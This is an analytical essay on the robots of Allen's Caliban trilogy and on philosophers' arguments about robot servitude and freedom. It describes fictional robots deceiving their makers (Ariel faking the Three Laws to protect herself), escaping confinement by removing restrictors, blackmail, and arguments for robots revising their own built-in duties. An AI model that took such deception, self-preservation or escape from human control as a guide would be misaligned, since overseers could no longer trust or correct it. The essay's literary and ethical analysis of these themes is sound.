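| Situation | Three-Law robot | Basis | New Law robot | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human orders it to destroy itself | Obeys, if the order overrides its regular duties | Novels | Need not obey; unclear if cooperation requires its destruction | Wording |
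| A stranger is in danger | Must try to help, even if this destroys it | Novels for the duty to help, wording for the sacrifice | May help if this is safe; otherwise must stay away, or faces a conflict if the stranger asks for help | Wording |
| A human gives it a pointless chore | Does the chore | Novels | Need not obey; may ask what the chore is for and probably decline | Novels for not having to obey, wording for the rest |
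| A human attacks it | Cannot fight back; may run until ordered to stop | Novels for not fighting back, wording for running | Cannot fight back; may run and ignore orders to stop | Novels for the ban on injury, wording for running |
| Two humans give it opposite instructions | Follows the stronger instruction | Novels | Looks for a way to serve both; no rule if there is none | Wording |

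## Caliban and Ariel: robots with no laws

Leving built Caliban to find out what rules a robot would arrive at if nobody gave it any. Dunn describes him as "designed to discover his own set of laws". Leving could leave the laws out because Caliban has a gravitonic brain.

### The experiment

Nothing in Caliban's brain restrained him, so the safety of the experiment depended on keeping him in the laboratory, which Leving never meant him to leave. Robots normally carry a long-lasting atomic power supply, but according to TV Tropes, Caliban has a rechargeable cell that lasts only a few days because he was built for one short experiment. The cell would also limit how far he could get if he escaped, whether or not Leving intended that.

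She also limited what he knows. Caliban has a database that supplies facts as he needs them, but it omits some subjects, and he has evidently never heard of the Three Laws. She probably left them out because a robot that knew the laws might copy them, and then the experiment would not show what he could work out alone.

In Allen's opening chapter, these precautions fail on the first night, when Caliban sees an open door at the far end of the room and walks through it.

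According to TV Tropes, Caliban has a built-in "single overriding objective" that drives him, although he doesn't know it. The page doesn't name the objective, but Dunn's account of the experiment suggests that it is to find laws of his own. That would fit the opening, where he asks himself where, who and what he is within moments of waking.

If this inference is right, the objective works differently from a law. The First Law forbids certain acts, but a drive to find rules only keeps Caliban looking for them, and bad rules would satisfy it as well as good ones. The inference would also qualify SFE's claim that Caliban has "complete free will" and develops his own sense of ethics. The publisher's copy on Open Library calls him "a robot without guilt or conscience", which describes him fairly on the first night but poorly by the end of the trilogy.

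### Two days in Hades

When Caliban wakes and finds Leving bleeding at his feet, he recognises "woman", "young" and "blood" at once, but he can't learn from the database who she is or what has happened to her. He kneels, puts a finger in the blood, and notices that it is cooling and starting to clot. He reasons that it ought to be sticky, and presses his finger and thumb together to check.

Caliban also has a strange feeling that he ought to be having some deep-rooted reaction and isn't. This is puzzling, because a robot that never had the First Law shouldn't be able to miss it. Perhaps Leving adapted his brain from a design that assumed the law, or perhaps something in the database connects blood with alarm. Either way, Caliban isn't a blank slate. He already has preferences too. He doesn't want to stand in a pool of blood and would like to be somewhere more pleasant, so he leaves.

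The reviewer at The Science Fiction Review points out that a normal robot would have sent for help immediately. Daabor 5132, the maintenance robot, does so and suffers a mental breakdown because of the injury, while Caliban walks away unharmed from a woman who might have died. He is hard to blame, since he doesn't understand that she is in danger and has no reason to think there is anybody to call. But the episode counts against the design, as a robot built without the First Law should at least be able to recognise an emergency.

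Caliban first speaks when a gang of Settler robot-bashers confronts him, and he discovers that his voice is deep and commanding. One of the first orders he receives is from a drunk, who tells him to shoot himself. The gang relies on Three-Law robots having to obey orders, but Caliban is under no such compulsion. When the gang attacks him, he fights back, and the injuries he causes scare its members into giving up robot-bashing.

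From then on, Caliban obeys an order only if he thinks it serves some purpose, and TV Tropes suggests that the drunk may have influenced this. It is the first of his rules that can be stated with any confidence, and he bases it on a very poor sample of humanity. If his first order had been to carry a child out of a fire, he might have been more willing to obey orders in general.

The rule resembles the New Second Law, since both make a robot ask what an order is for. But the drunk's order had a purpose, to amuse the gang, so Caliban must mean a purpose that he accepts himself. Unlike a New Law robot, he doesn't have to start from the human's aim.

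The police chase Caliban for two days. Dunn complains that they are slow to notice that their suspect doesn't know the Three Laws, which they work out only from his behaviour and a report by a supervisor robot. The hunt is chaotic. A deputy named Jakdall, looking for a red robot, shoots a harmless green one and then protests that he is colour-blind. Kresh shouts at officers who would have ruined everything if their aim had been better. Caliban has to keep his power cell charged, or he will shut down and become an easy target.

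Donald approaches the problem more intelligently. He tries to simulate how a murderous robot would have behaved in Caliban's position, to judge how much of a threat Caliban is. Imagining such a robot nearly destroys him, but he draws some useful conclusions. The method is sound, though one difference is obvious even without a simulation. Caliban walked away from a human who was lying unconscious in front of him, which a robot that wanted to kill humans would hardly have done.

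### Caliban's reasons for not killing

By the second novel everybody knows that Caliban has no laws, and many people assume that he will eventually murder somebody. He answers that, since everyone knows what he is, the police would probably track him down and shoot him if he killed a person without a very good reason. After the hunt in Hades, he has good grounds for believing this.

Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) describes a shopkeeper who charges inexperienced customers a fair price because honesty is good for business. He does the right thing, but he would have no reason to do it if cheating became profitable. Caliban's argument has the same limit, because it gives him no reason to spare somebody he could kill without being found out. It also doesn't establish what would count as a "very good reason", except perhaps one the police would accept.

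Prudence may not be Caliban's only reason, though. A frightened human is more likely to believe that a robot fears being shot than that it has a conscience, so it makes sense for him to cite prudence even if he has other reasons.

In his debate with Prospero in *Inferno*, Caliban believes that humans have souls, though he isn't sure what a soul is, and is equally certain that robots have none. He didn't get this belief from the society around him, since the Spacers have abandoned religion and the Settlers seem to have done the same. He says robots cannot "care about things outside ourselves or our programming or our laws".

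If humans have something precious that robots lack, there is a moral reason not to kill a human, because of what it does to the victim, whatever the police may do afterwards. But Caliban's claim about robots undermines this reason, because a robot that can't care about anything outside itself or its programming can't care about a human soul either.

The claim is also doubtful as a description of robots. Caliban is speaking to Prospero, who passionately hates Three-Law robots and has stayed on Purgatory to help others escape when he could have left himself. Caliban doesn't fit the claim well either. He joins Prospero in trying to blackmail Governor Grieg into freeing the New Law robots, although he isn't one of them and has more to fear from a scandal than most. He seems to be trying to help them, though blackmail is a bad way to do it.

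A scene in *Utopia* is clearer. While the New Law robots are preparing to leave Valhalla, Prospero orders a tenth of them to a site only a few kilometres from the predicted edge of the first crater, because he wants to build a seaport there. He justifies the danger by appealing to the needs of the many. Caliban objects, although he has nothing obvious to gain, so his objection is hard to explain as prudence.

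### Prospero or Beddle

Caliban's decision to save Beddle, the Ironhead leader whom Prospero has trapped in the path of the comet, is harder to interpret. He had some reason to do it for his own protection. He expected people to blame him for any crime, which is why he had turned himself in to the police. On the flight to Valhalla he had also called off the robots' search before he knew that he could save Beddle, so he would have been an obvious suspect if Beddle had died.

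But he didn't have to be on that flight. When he worked out who had taken Beddle, he was in a police cell far from the comet, with two witnesses. He could have told Devray, the police commander, what he knew and stayed there. A robot who cared only about his own survival would not have flown into the impact zone a few hours before impact to rescue a man who wanted to exterminate his friends.

With his message, Caliban sent the other rescuers home and became the only one left. Kresh vouched for him to Unit Dee, the robot steering the comet. The planet's safety then depended on Caliban keeping his word, though no law compelled him to.

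At Valhalla, Caliban finds that Prospero has shot his own followers in the back of the head, as he had shot Beddle's robots. TV Tropes takes this as a sign that Prospero has begun to enjoy killing, since he did not hate New Law robots. Caliban considers both Prospero and Beddle evil. He kills Prospero and saves Beddle, who, on the evidence, had not shown himself willing to kill his own kind.

This principle is strange. Beddle had set out to blow up a city full of robots, and he passes only because robots are not his kind. Caliban himself may fail, since he applies the principle by killing another robot with a gravitonic brain.

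There was a simpler argument, which didn't require deciding whether Prospero or Beddle was the worse character. Prospero was about to kill a helpless prisoner, so stopping him would save a life. Killing Beddle would have saved nobody, since he was no longer a danger to the city.

Still, Caliban's principle depends on what Beddle and Prospero have each done, whereas the First Law and Caliban's belief in souls would both favour Beddle for being human, whatever he had done. If Beddle had been murdering humans and Prospero had killed nobody, the same principle would have saved Prospero. This suggests that Caliban has worked out a moral rule for himself, as the experiment intended, although the rule isn't a very good one.

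Self-interest could explain everything Caliban does in the first novel, but by *Utopia* his reasons are recognisably moral. The quarrel over the seaport shows this at least as well as the rescue does.

### How Ariel passed

Ariel passes as a Three-Law robot until the end of *Caliban*, and she owes her disguise to a badly designed test.

In a double-blind test, neither the subjects nor their observers know which subject is which, so the observers' expectations can't affect the results. The roboticists normally set one up by giving the robots a series of strict orders, which works with robots that have to obey. They used the same procedure on a robot that was free to ignore any order.

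Suppose a laboratory has two identical-looking robots, one with the Three Laws and one with none, and orders each to stay at its own numbered station. The No Law robot persuades the other to change places. From then on, the records for each robot describe the other, and the observers don't notice, because the blinding keeps them from knowing which robot they are watching.

Ariel had learned the Three Laws as part of the experiment, so she knew what people expected of her. According to TV Tropes, Kresh's joke about handing a robot a sheet of paper with the laws on it describes Ariel quite well. She can follow the laws when it suits her, but nothing forces her to.

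Most of a Three-Law robot's daily behavior would be easy to imitate. A robot that fetches things when asked, speaks politely and never hits anyone behaves just as the laws require, and owners on Inferno have no reason to look closer. To keep up the disguise, Ariel must take orders all day from people she has no duty to obey. She accepts this because she puts her own existence first, which probably also explains why she attacked Leving, one of the people best placed to discover the mistake.

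The laboratory holds evidence of a second robot from the start. Donald finds two trails of bloody robot footprints leaving by different doors, and none leading in. Caliban made one of the trails without noticing. Kresh realizes much later that a second robot made the other, when he is searching the desert for Caliban and Welton mistakes another robot's footprints for Caliban's.

Donald suspects before Kresh does that Ariel lacks the Three Laws. As the two set out after Caliban in a storm, Donald suggests that Kresh take a training blaster, which simulates a real beam but does no damage. Kresh doesn't see why. Donald wants him to pretend to shoot a human in front of Ariel, because a Three-Law robot would leap in front of the gun before Kresh squeezed the trigger. Ariel protects herself instead. Donald can set up the fake shooting without violating his own First Law because he knows the gun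 is harmless.

The trap tests the part of Ariel's act that is hardest to fake. She can obey an order after thinking about it, but a rescue leaves her no time to think, and this one would apparently destroy her. Susan Calvin's falling-weight test in "Little Lost Robot" uses the same idea, but the robot Calvin is looking for knows about the search, whereas Ariel has no warning.

### Dunn's objection

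Dunn wondered about this test, pointing out that a robot that failed to move could just as well have been a New Law robot. He then supposed that Ariel's late attempt to imitate the old First Law had shown that she was hiding something, and he did not pursue the question further.

His objection to the test is correct. New Law robots have no duty to rescue anybody, so a robot that stands still could have the New Laws or no laws, but not the Three Laws.

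The late reaction shows that Ariel was pretending to be a Three-Law robot, but it doesn't settle the question either. A New Law robot that people had mistaken for a Three-Law robot might also pretend, since New Law robots can lie and have enemies to hide from.

Whoever attacked Leving injured a human, which the New First Law forbids, so a New Law robot couldn't have done it. The footprints suggest that the attacker was a robot, and the training blaster shows that it could have been Ariel, although her records indicated otherwise. The faulty double-blind test explains how a No Law robot could have been mislabeled. Dunn identified the culprit when he read about the test, roughly a hundred pages before Kresh did.

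The footprints and the study are independent evidence against Ariel, so Donald's test only has to show that she isn't bound by the Three Laws, and it does that well. The argument would be weaker if the case rested on the blaster alone, because Kresh would be assuming that she had attacked Leving in order to prove that she could have.

A test to distinguish New Law robots from No Law robots would be harder to design. Kresh might give a robot a training blaster that it believed was real and invite it to shoot somebody. A robot that fired would have no First Law of either kind. But a refusal would prove nothing, because Caliban would presumably refuse too.

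### One brain, two outcomes

Ariel and Caliban have the same kind of brain, and neither has any laws. Several other things differ, however:

| | Caliban | Ariel |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the Three Laws | None when he wakes | Learned them for her experiment |
| Who knows there are no laws | Everybody, by the second novel | Nobody, until Donald works it out |
| What self-interest recommends | Avoid anything that looks like murder | Prevent anyone from finding out |
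| Treatment of humans | Injures people who attack him and rescues an enemy | Attacks Leving and lets a person apparently be shot |

The third row matters most. In the first novel, both robots could be acting on the same motive. People know that Caliban has no laws, so he would be the first suspect in any killing, which gives him a selfish reason not to harm humans. Ariel is safe only while people believe that she couldn't hurt them, so anyone who learns the truth is a threat to her. A purely selfish robot might behave like Caliban in his position and like Ariel in hers. Only the later novels, in which Caliban takes risks for others, give much reason to think that he is morally better than she is.

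Caliban is a counterexample to the claim, which Donald may believe, that a robot with no laws is bound to become a murderer, and Ariel is one to the hope that a robot left to find its own ethics will turn out well. They don't show which outcome is more likely. If one in ten No Law robots would attack people, two picked at random would include exactly one attacker 18% of the time. The figure is also 18% if nine in ten would attack people, and 50% if half would. One good robot and one bad one are therefore compatible with almost any rate, and Allen chose these two for the plot rather than at random.

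The two cases also can't show what caused the difference between Caliban and Ariel. Ariel may have turned out badly because she spent her existence in hiding, because knowing the laws taught her how to deceive people, or because of some accident in her brain. Leving's original experiment could not have settled this, even if Caliban had stayed in the laboratory. He would have spent a few days under observation, with little chance to hurt anybody and no experiences that might make him want to. Ariel had also behaved well enough under observation for people to believe that she had the Three Laws.

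## Whether New Law robots are still servants

Leving wanted the New Laws to make robots humanity's partners instead of its slaves. Dunn says only that they make robots "more free, and less slave". Prospero is gloomier than either. In the prelude to *Inferno*, he looks towards the island of Purgatory and thinks of the "half-free, half-slave existence" that is all he has ever known. He resents humans and may be exaggerating, but the arrangements on the island mostly support his view.

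### Confined to Purgatory

The New Law robots exist to help repair the climate, and the authorities keep them on Purgatory, where the work is. Each robot contains a restrictor that picks up a control signal from the island's central peak. If the robot goes outside the permitted radius, it shuts down.

A Three-Law robot would not need a restrictor. Its owner could order it to stay on the island, and it would stay unless a human was in danger somewhere else. A New Law robot need not obey such an order, so the authorities use a restrictor instead. This restores much of the human control that Leving took out of the Second Law, but it doesn't affect how the robot thinks. A New Law robot can hate the island and plan to leave it, and many do.

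The people of Inferno had some reason to be careful. These robots were new, could lie, and had no duty to rescue anyone, and Caliban had walked out of Leving's laboratory on his first night. Keeping them on one island for a trial period would have been prudent, but shooting the ones who leave is much harder to justify.

Prospero needs money at every stage of an escape, to bribe guards, to pay the "pull artists" who take out supposedly unremovable restrictors, and to hire a smuggler with a ship. On the night he pays Fiyle, the plan is for the guard watching the security screens to say he feels ill at three in the morning, have his staff robot help him to his quarters, and leave the recording system off as if he had forgotten it. The fugitives have until four to board. The guard expects to be back at his post by then, and if anything is out of place he will turn them all in. The guard's robot,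 presumably a Three-Law robot, helps the others escape by looking after a man who says he is unwell.

People on Inferno call the fugitives "rustbacks". TV Tropes traces the word to an American slur for undocumented Mexican immigrants and questions how anyone on Inferno could know it. The smuggler Fiyle shows Prospero a little sympathy, remarking that things must be hard if the robots will pay so much to leave. The other smugglers care only about their profits, and one gang helps to murder Governor Grieg because he might threaten them. The smugglers do the most to get New Law robots off the island, but their trade depends on the rest remaining captive. If Grieg had freed the robots, they would have had no use for smugglers, and if he had destroyed them, there would have been nobody to smuggle.

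The money doesn't buy legal freedom either. When enslaved people in the Americas bought their freedom, they normally paid the owner, who then gave up his claim. Prospero pays criminals instead, so a robot that reaches the mainland is still legally a runaway.

### Unwelcome on the mainland

Leving could change the robots but not how their neighbours saw them. Many Spacers regard New Law robots as an unnatural perversion, and by the time of *Utopia* some Spacers attack them. In the first novel, Settlers destroyed robots for fun, while Spacers could not imagine life without them. The Spacers evidently valued robots most for their obedience.

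Three-Law robots share the Spacers' opinion and often deny that the newcomers are robots, so Donald calls them "pseudo-robots". When Grieg dies, Donald's main suspects are Caliban and Prospero. Several humans point out flaws in his theory, but he doesn't fully give it up until Kresh exposes the real culprit.

Some of this hostility follows from the First Law. A robot that must prevent harm would see a New Law robot as a hazard, because it is strong and is allowed to stand by while somebody dies. Caliban, who has no laws, is a worse hazard. That would explain wariness, but not why Donald *wants* them to be guilty, which looks more like ordinary prejudice.

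Prospero despises Three-Law robots in return. According to TV Tropes, the other New Law robots don't seem to share his contempt, because they are too busy trying to survive.

### Valhalla and its ruler

The robots who escape Purgatory build Valhalla, and after the second novel the whole New Law population lives there. TV Tropes calls the move an exile, but it is also roughly what Prospero had asked for when he tried to blackmail Grieg into letting the New Law robots go.

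Valhalla is the best evidence that the New Laws make robots more than servants, because the robots built the city without orders and no human needed one there. It fits less well with the idea of partnership, since the robots are freer there largely because they keep humans at a distance. On Purgatory, they work beside humans but are not free. They hide Valhalla's location even from their few human friends, which is a reasonable precaution given Beddle's attempt to blow up the city.

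Even in Valhalla, the New Law robots' safety depends on what humans decide. Switzer's review of the third novel, *Utopia*, quotes a robot, most likely Caliban, telling Prospero that "like it or not, we survive at their sufferance". The speaker doesn't worship humans but respects their power, since they can destroy the robots, who cannot destroy them in return.

Prospero appoints himself the city's leader. TV Tropes says the novel strongly implies that he keeps his position by bullying, and that by the time of the comet he is more or less a dictator. His suspicions threaten to drive away the humans who still help him, and he can no longer tell what is good for the New Law robots from his own plans.

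This is very different from how Prospero behaves in *Inferno*, where he organises other robots' escapes and refuses to take a place on the ship himself. Some of the change may come from habit. Smuggling fugitives off an island takes secrecy, quick decisions by one person and followers who don't ask many questions, and the leader of a hidden city under threat can easily justify continuing in the same way.

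The New Laws don't protect robots from one another, so they don't restrain Prospero. No robot has to obey him, but one that quarrels with him has no court to appeal to and no other city to move to.

His worst decision as a ruler, before he starts killing his followers, is to send a tenth of the population to his port site beside the first crater. He says he means to use whatever opportunities the impact gives him.

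A port would be useful because the comet is supposed to create a sea, and robots with their own harbour would depend less on people like Fiyle. But the robots could have waited somewhere safe and moved in after the impact. The edge of the crater is only a prediction, and Kaelor, who had been through the calculations, doubted that anyone could steer the comet precisely enough. An impact also buries the ground just outside its crater in debris. The best argument for going early is that robots with no legal claim to land can hold it only by getting there first, but that would take only a handful of them rather than a tenth.

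The order also fits badly with the New Third Law, since staying away from the crater injures nobody, and none of the four laws mentions the needs of the many. Any robots who went willingly must have thought the danger was small or that defying Prospero was more dangerous.

### Orders, legal standing and design

A slave lacks freedom from other people's orders and lacks legal standing, which means being able to own things, make a complaint or leave. A robot may also lack a say in its own design, meaning what it wants and what it cannot do.

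The New Laws free robots from having to obey orders, which is a real gain, although nobody knows exactly how much the duty to cooperate limits that freedom.

The New Laws cannot grant legal standing, because they are instructions in a robot's brain, while legal standing depends on what humans must do for the robot. Only a government could provide it, as the people campaigning for Andrew in "The Bicentennial Man" recognised. Even if Inferno's standard punishment for runaways means that it holds New Law robots responsible for their actions, they could still have no rights. American slave states put enslaved people on trial for crimes while treating them as property in most other matters.

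The comet plan shows what the robots lose by this. When a government wants to flood a valley for a dam, the human villagers can usually, at least formally, demand a hearing and compensation. The New Law robots instead learn from Fiyle, who also informs the Settlers and the Ironheads, that a comet may land on their city. Because the city's location is secret, it is also harder to object on its behalf. But Leving is married to the governor by then, so she is better placed than most inventors to ask for a hearing for her creations.

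The New Laws also don't give robots a say in their design. Leving wrote the laws before any New Law robot existed, and the robots cannot change them. A designer could let a gravitonic robot revise its own laws. It is less obvious whether withholding that ability is wrong, because humans don't choose what they are like either. Philosophers have argued about this question, mostly by imagining robots that are delighted to serve.

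### Robots that want to serve

The philosopher Steve Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends building robots designed to want to do jobs people dislike. He agrees that slavery is wrong, but thinks it requires forcing somebody to work against their will, so in his view a robot that loves clean laundry as much as people love food is not a slave when it does the washing. He compares such robots to retrievers, which are bred to love fetching. Throwing a stick for a retriever does it no wrong, and refusing to let it fetch seems unkind. He limits the defence to robots that have these desires from the start, because altering the desires of somebody who already exists would plainly be wrong.

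Petersen also answers followers of Kant, who hold that one must respect a person's autonomy. If the laundry robot is capable of autonomy, respecting that autonomy means letting the robot pursue its own end, which is laundry. If it isn't, using it is no worse than using a washing machine.

This defence suits Donald much better than Prospero. Donald wants to look after Kresh and would be miserable if someone stopped him. The New Law robots have wishes beyond their work, and some of them pay criminals to get them off the island. On Petersen's definition, then, the New Law partners are closer to being slaves than the Three Law servants are. Leving is partly responsible, because her Fourth Law lets robots do as they like but the restrictor stops them.

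The robots on Purgatory may not object to the work itself. The crew that wants 100 per cent efficiency evidently cares about it, and some robots might choose to stay even if they were allowed to leave. Petersen's definition would then imply that they are not slaves, since they are doing what they want. That seems wrong, because a worker whose employer will shoot him if he resigns is not free, even if he enjoys his job.

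Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, deny that willingness to serve is enough. They imagine Robo-Jeeves, a butler with a human-like mind who would burn off his legs to make his owner smile. He is happy, but he values himself far less than he should, and they blame his makers for this. They hold that a machine that deserves the same moral consideration as a human should have an appropriate sense of its own worth.

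They also think that Robo-Jeeves's desires depend too heavily on his owner's. If the owner, Bertie Wooster, prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, Jeeves has to adopt the same circular preferences. If Wooster dies, Jeeves has to rebuild all his desires, whereas Wooster could grieve for Jeeves and still want most of what he wanted before.

The Three Laws fail the self-respect test badly. A robot that lets a gang in the street talk it into destroying itself gives up its life for something even more trivial than Wooster's smile. Leving's Third Law removes most of the problem, and Prospero does not undervalue himself.

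Another of Schwitzgebel and Garza's rules is that a machine able to reflect on its values should get the time and experience to explore them, and possibly to change them. They compare two space probes that are about to dive into the sun for science. One wakes up already wanting to do it and launches itself at once. The other makes the same decision after a childhood, an education and some thought about other ways of living. Their desires may be identical, but the second probe's choice is more its own. The New Laws meet this rule only in part. New Law robots can develop new interests, which led to Valhalla, but they have a duty to cooperate from the moment they wake, and no amount of experience can remove it.

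In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) argues that creating willing servants impairs their autonomy. He means machines about as intelligent as humans that are happy in their work, are free to leave, and have no desires unconnected with serving. Such a servant vacuums only because somebody else wants a clean room. Bales compares it with the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband likes and invites the guests he wants to see, but who, unlike the servant, has some wishes of her own. Bales calls a relationship in which one party's life is about the other's wishes, and not the reverse, "not a partnership but a hierarchy."

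Leving's robots mostly escape this objection, because they want things that have nothing to do with humans. On one theory Bales discusses, designers can ensure that machines serve people to some extent without impairing their autonomy, if the machines have a wider range of desires and can give many of them up. He sets aside complaints about ownership and force, since his imagined servants would serve without either. On Purgatory those complaints matter most, and they don't require a theory of autonomy.

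Another part of Bales's argument is more awkward for Leving. He holds that a creature is less autonomous if its creator chose its desires to serve the creator's own interests, whatever those desires are. Leving's case against the old robots is almost entirely about the harm they do to people. If she let the new robots do as they like so that their owners would learn to do things for themselves, then even the robots' free time is there for human benefit.

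I think this would be too harsh a verdict.

Parents on a family farm may have children partly because they need help with the harvest. Few people think this ruins the children's autonomy, as long as it isn't the only reason and the children may leave when they grow up. Bales suspects that a creature can still be autonomous if its maker chooses its goals with its flourishing in mind and leaves it substantial freedom in how to pursue them. Leving's motives were probably mixed, as most parents' are, but Inferno did not give the robots the freedom to leave.

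### A built-in duty to cooperate

The objection to Robo-Jeeves applies only partly to a duty to cooperate, because such a duty leaves the robot some judgement of its own. But the robot still didn't choose the duty and can't give it up, and in those respects cooperation is no better than obedience.

The obvious reply is that humans are in the same position. Evolution gave people a disposition to work together, and parents and teachers strengthen it, all without the child's consent. Petersen's *Designing People to Serve* develops a version of this reply by imagining a machine, the Person-o-Matic, that can build a person to any specification. If natural selection someday produced humans who liked nothing better than helping others, it would not be wrong to give birth to one. The machine could make a molecule-for-molecule copy of such a human, and it is hard to see why the copy should be less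 free than the original.

Bales, like Schwitzgebel and Garza, would answer that a mind's history matters, so two identical minds can differ in how far their desires are their own. Readers who find that implausible will side with Petersen. But his reply doesn't rescue the New Second Law, because he adds a condition the law doesn't meet. He says people can resist even their strongest built-in desires, as Gandhi did when he fasted, and a designed person could do the same by reflecting on what it wants. A New Law robot cannot override its built-in drive to cooperate. Prospero gets around the laws by reinterpreting them, but he never rejects one.

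Human workers who think an arrangement is unfair can stop work until it improves. If the New Law robots on Purgatory all did the same, they would apparently be breaking the Second Law, unless "cooperate" leaves room for a strike. Prospero's attempt to blackmail Grieg was dishonest and badly planned, but he may not have had many other ways to put pressure on a governor.

Human cooperation is also mostly mutual. People who always take and never help soon find that others stop helping them. The New Second Law requires robots to cooperate with humans but requires nothing of humans in return, and it doesn't even require robots to cooperate with each other. Petersen notices a similar gap in Asimov's laws. His imaginary helpers would behave much like Three-Law robots, except that they would help other artificial people too. Extending Leving's law to cover robots would be easy and would have given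 Prospero's followers some claim on his cooperation, but no change to the robots could give them a claim on the Spacers' cooperation.

Leving could also have let robots revise their duty under the Second Law, which is roughly what Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend. A New Law robot might work under that law for ten years, say, and then decide whether to keep it. Schwitzgebel and Garza admit that machines free to change their values would be less useful and more dangerous to humans, and that it might be wiser never to build them. Prospero would surely be one of the first robots on Inferno to ask for such a revision, and he would want to discuss changing the First Law too.
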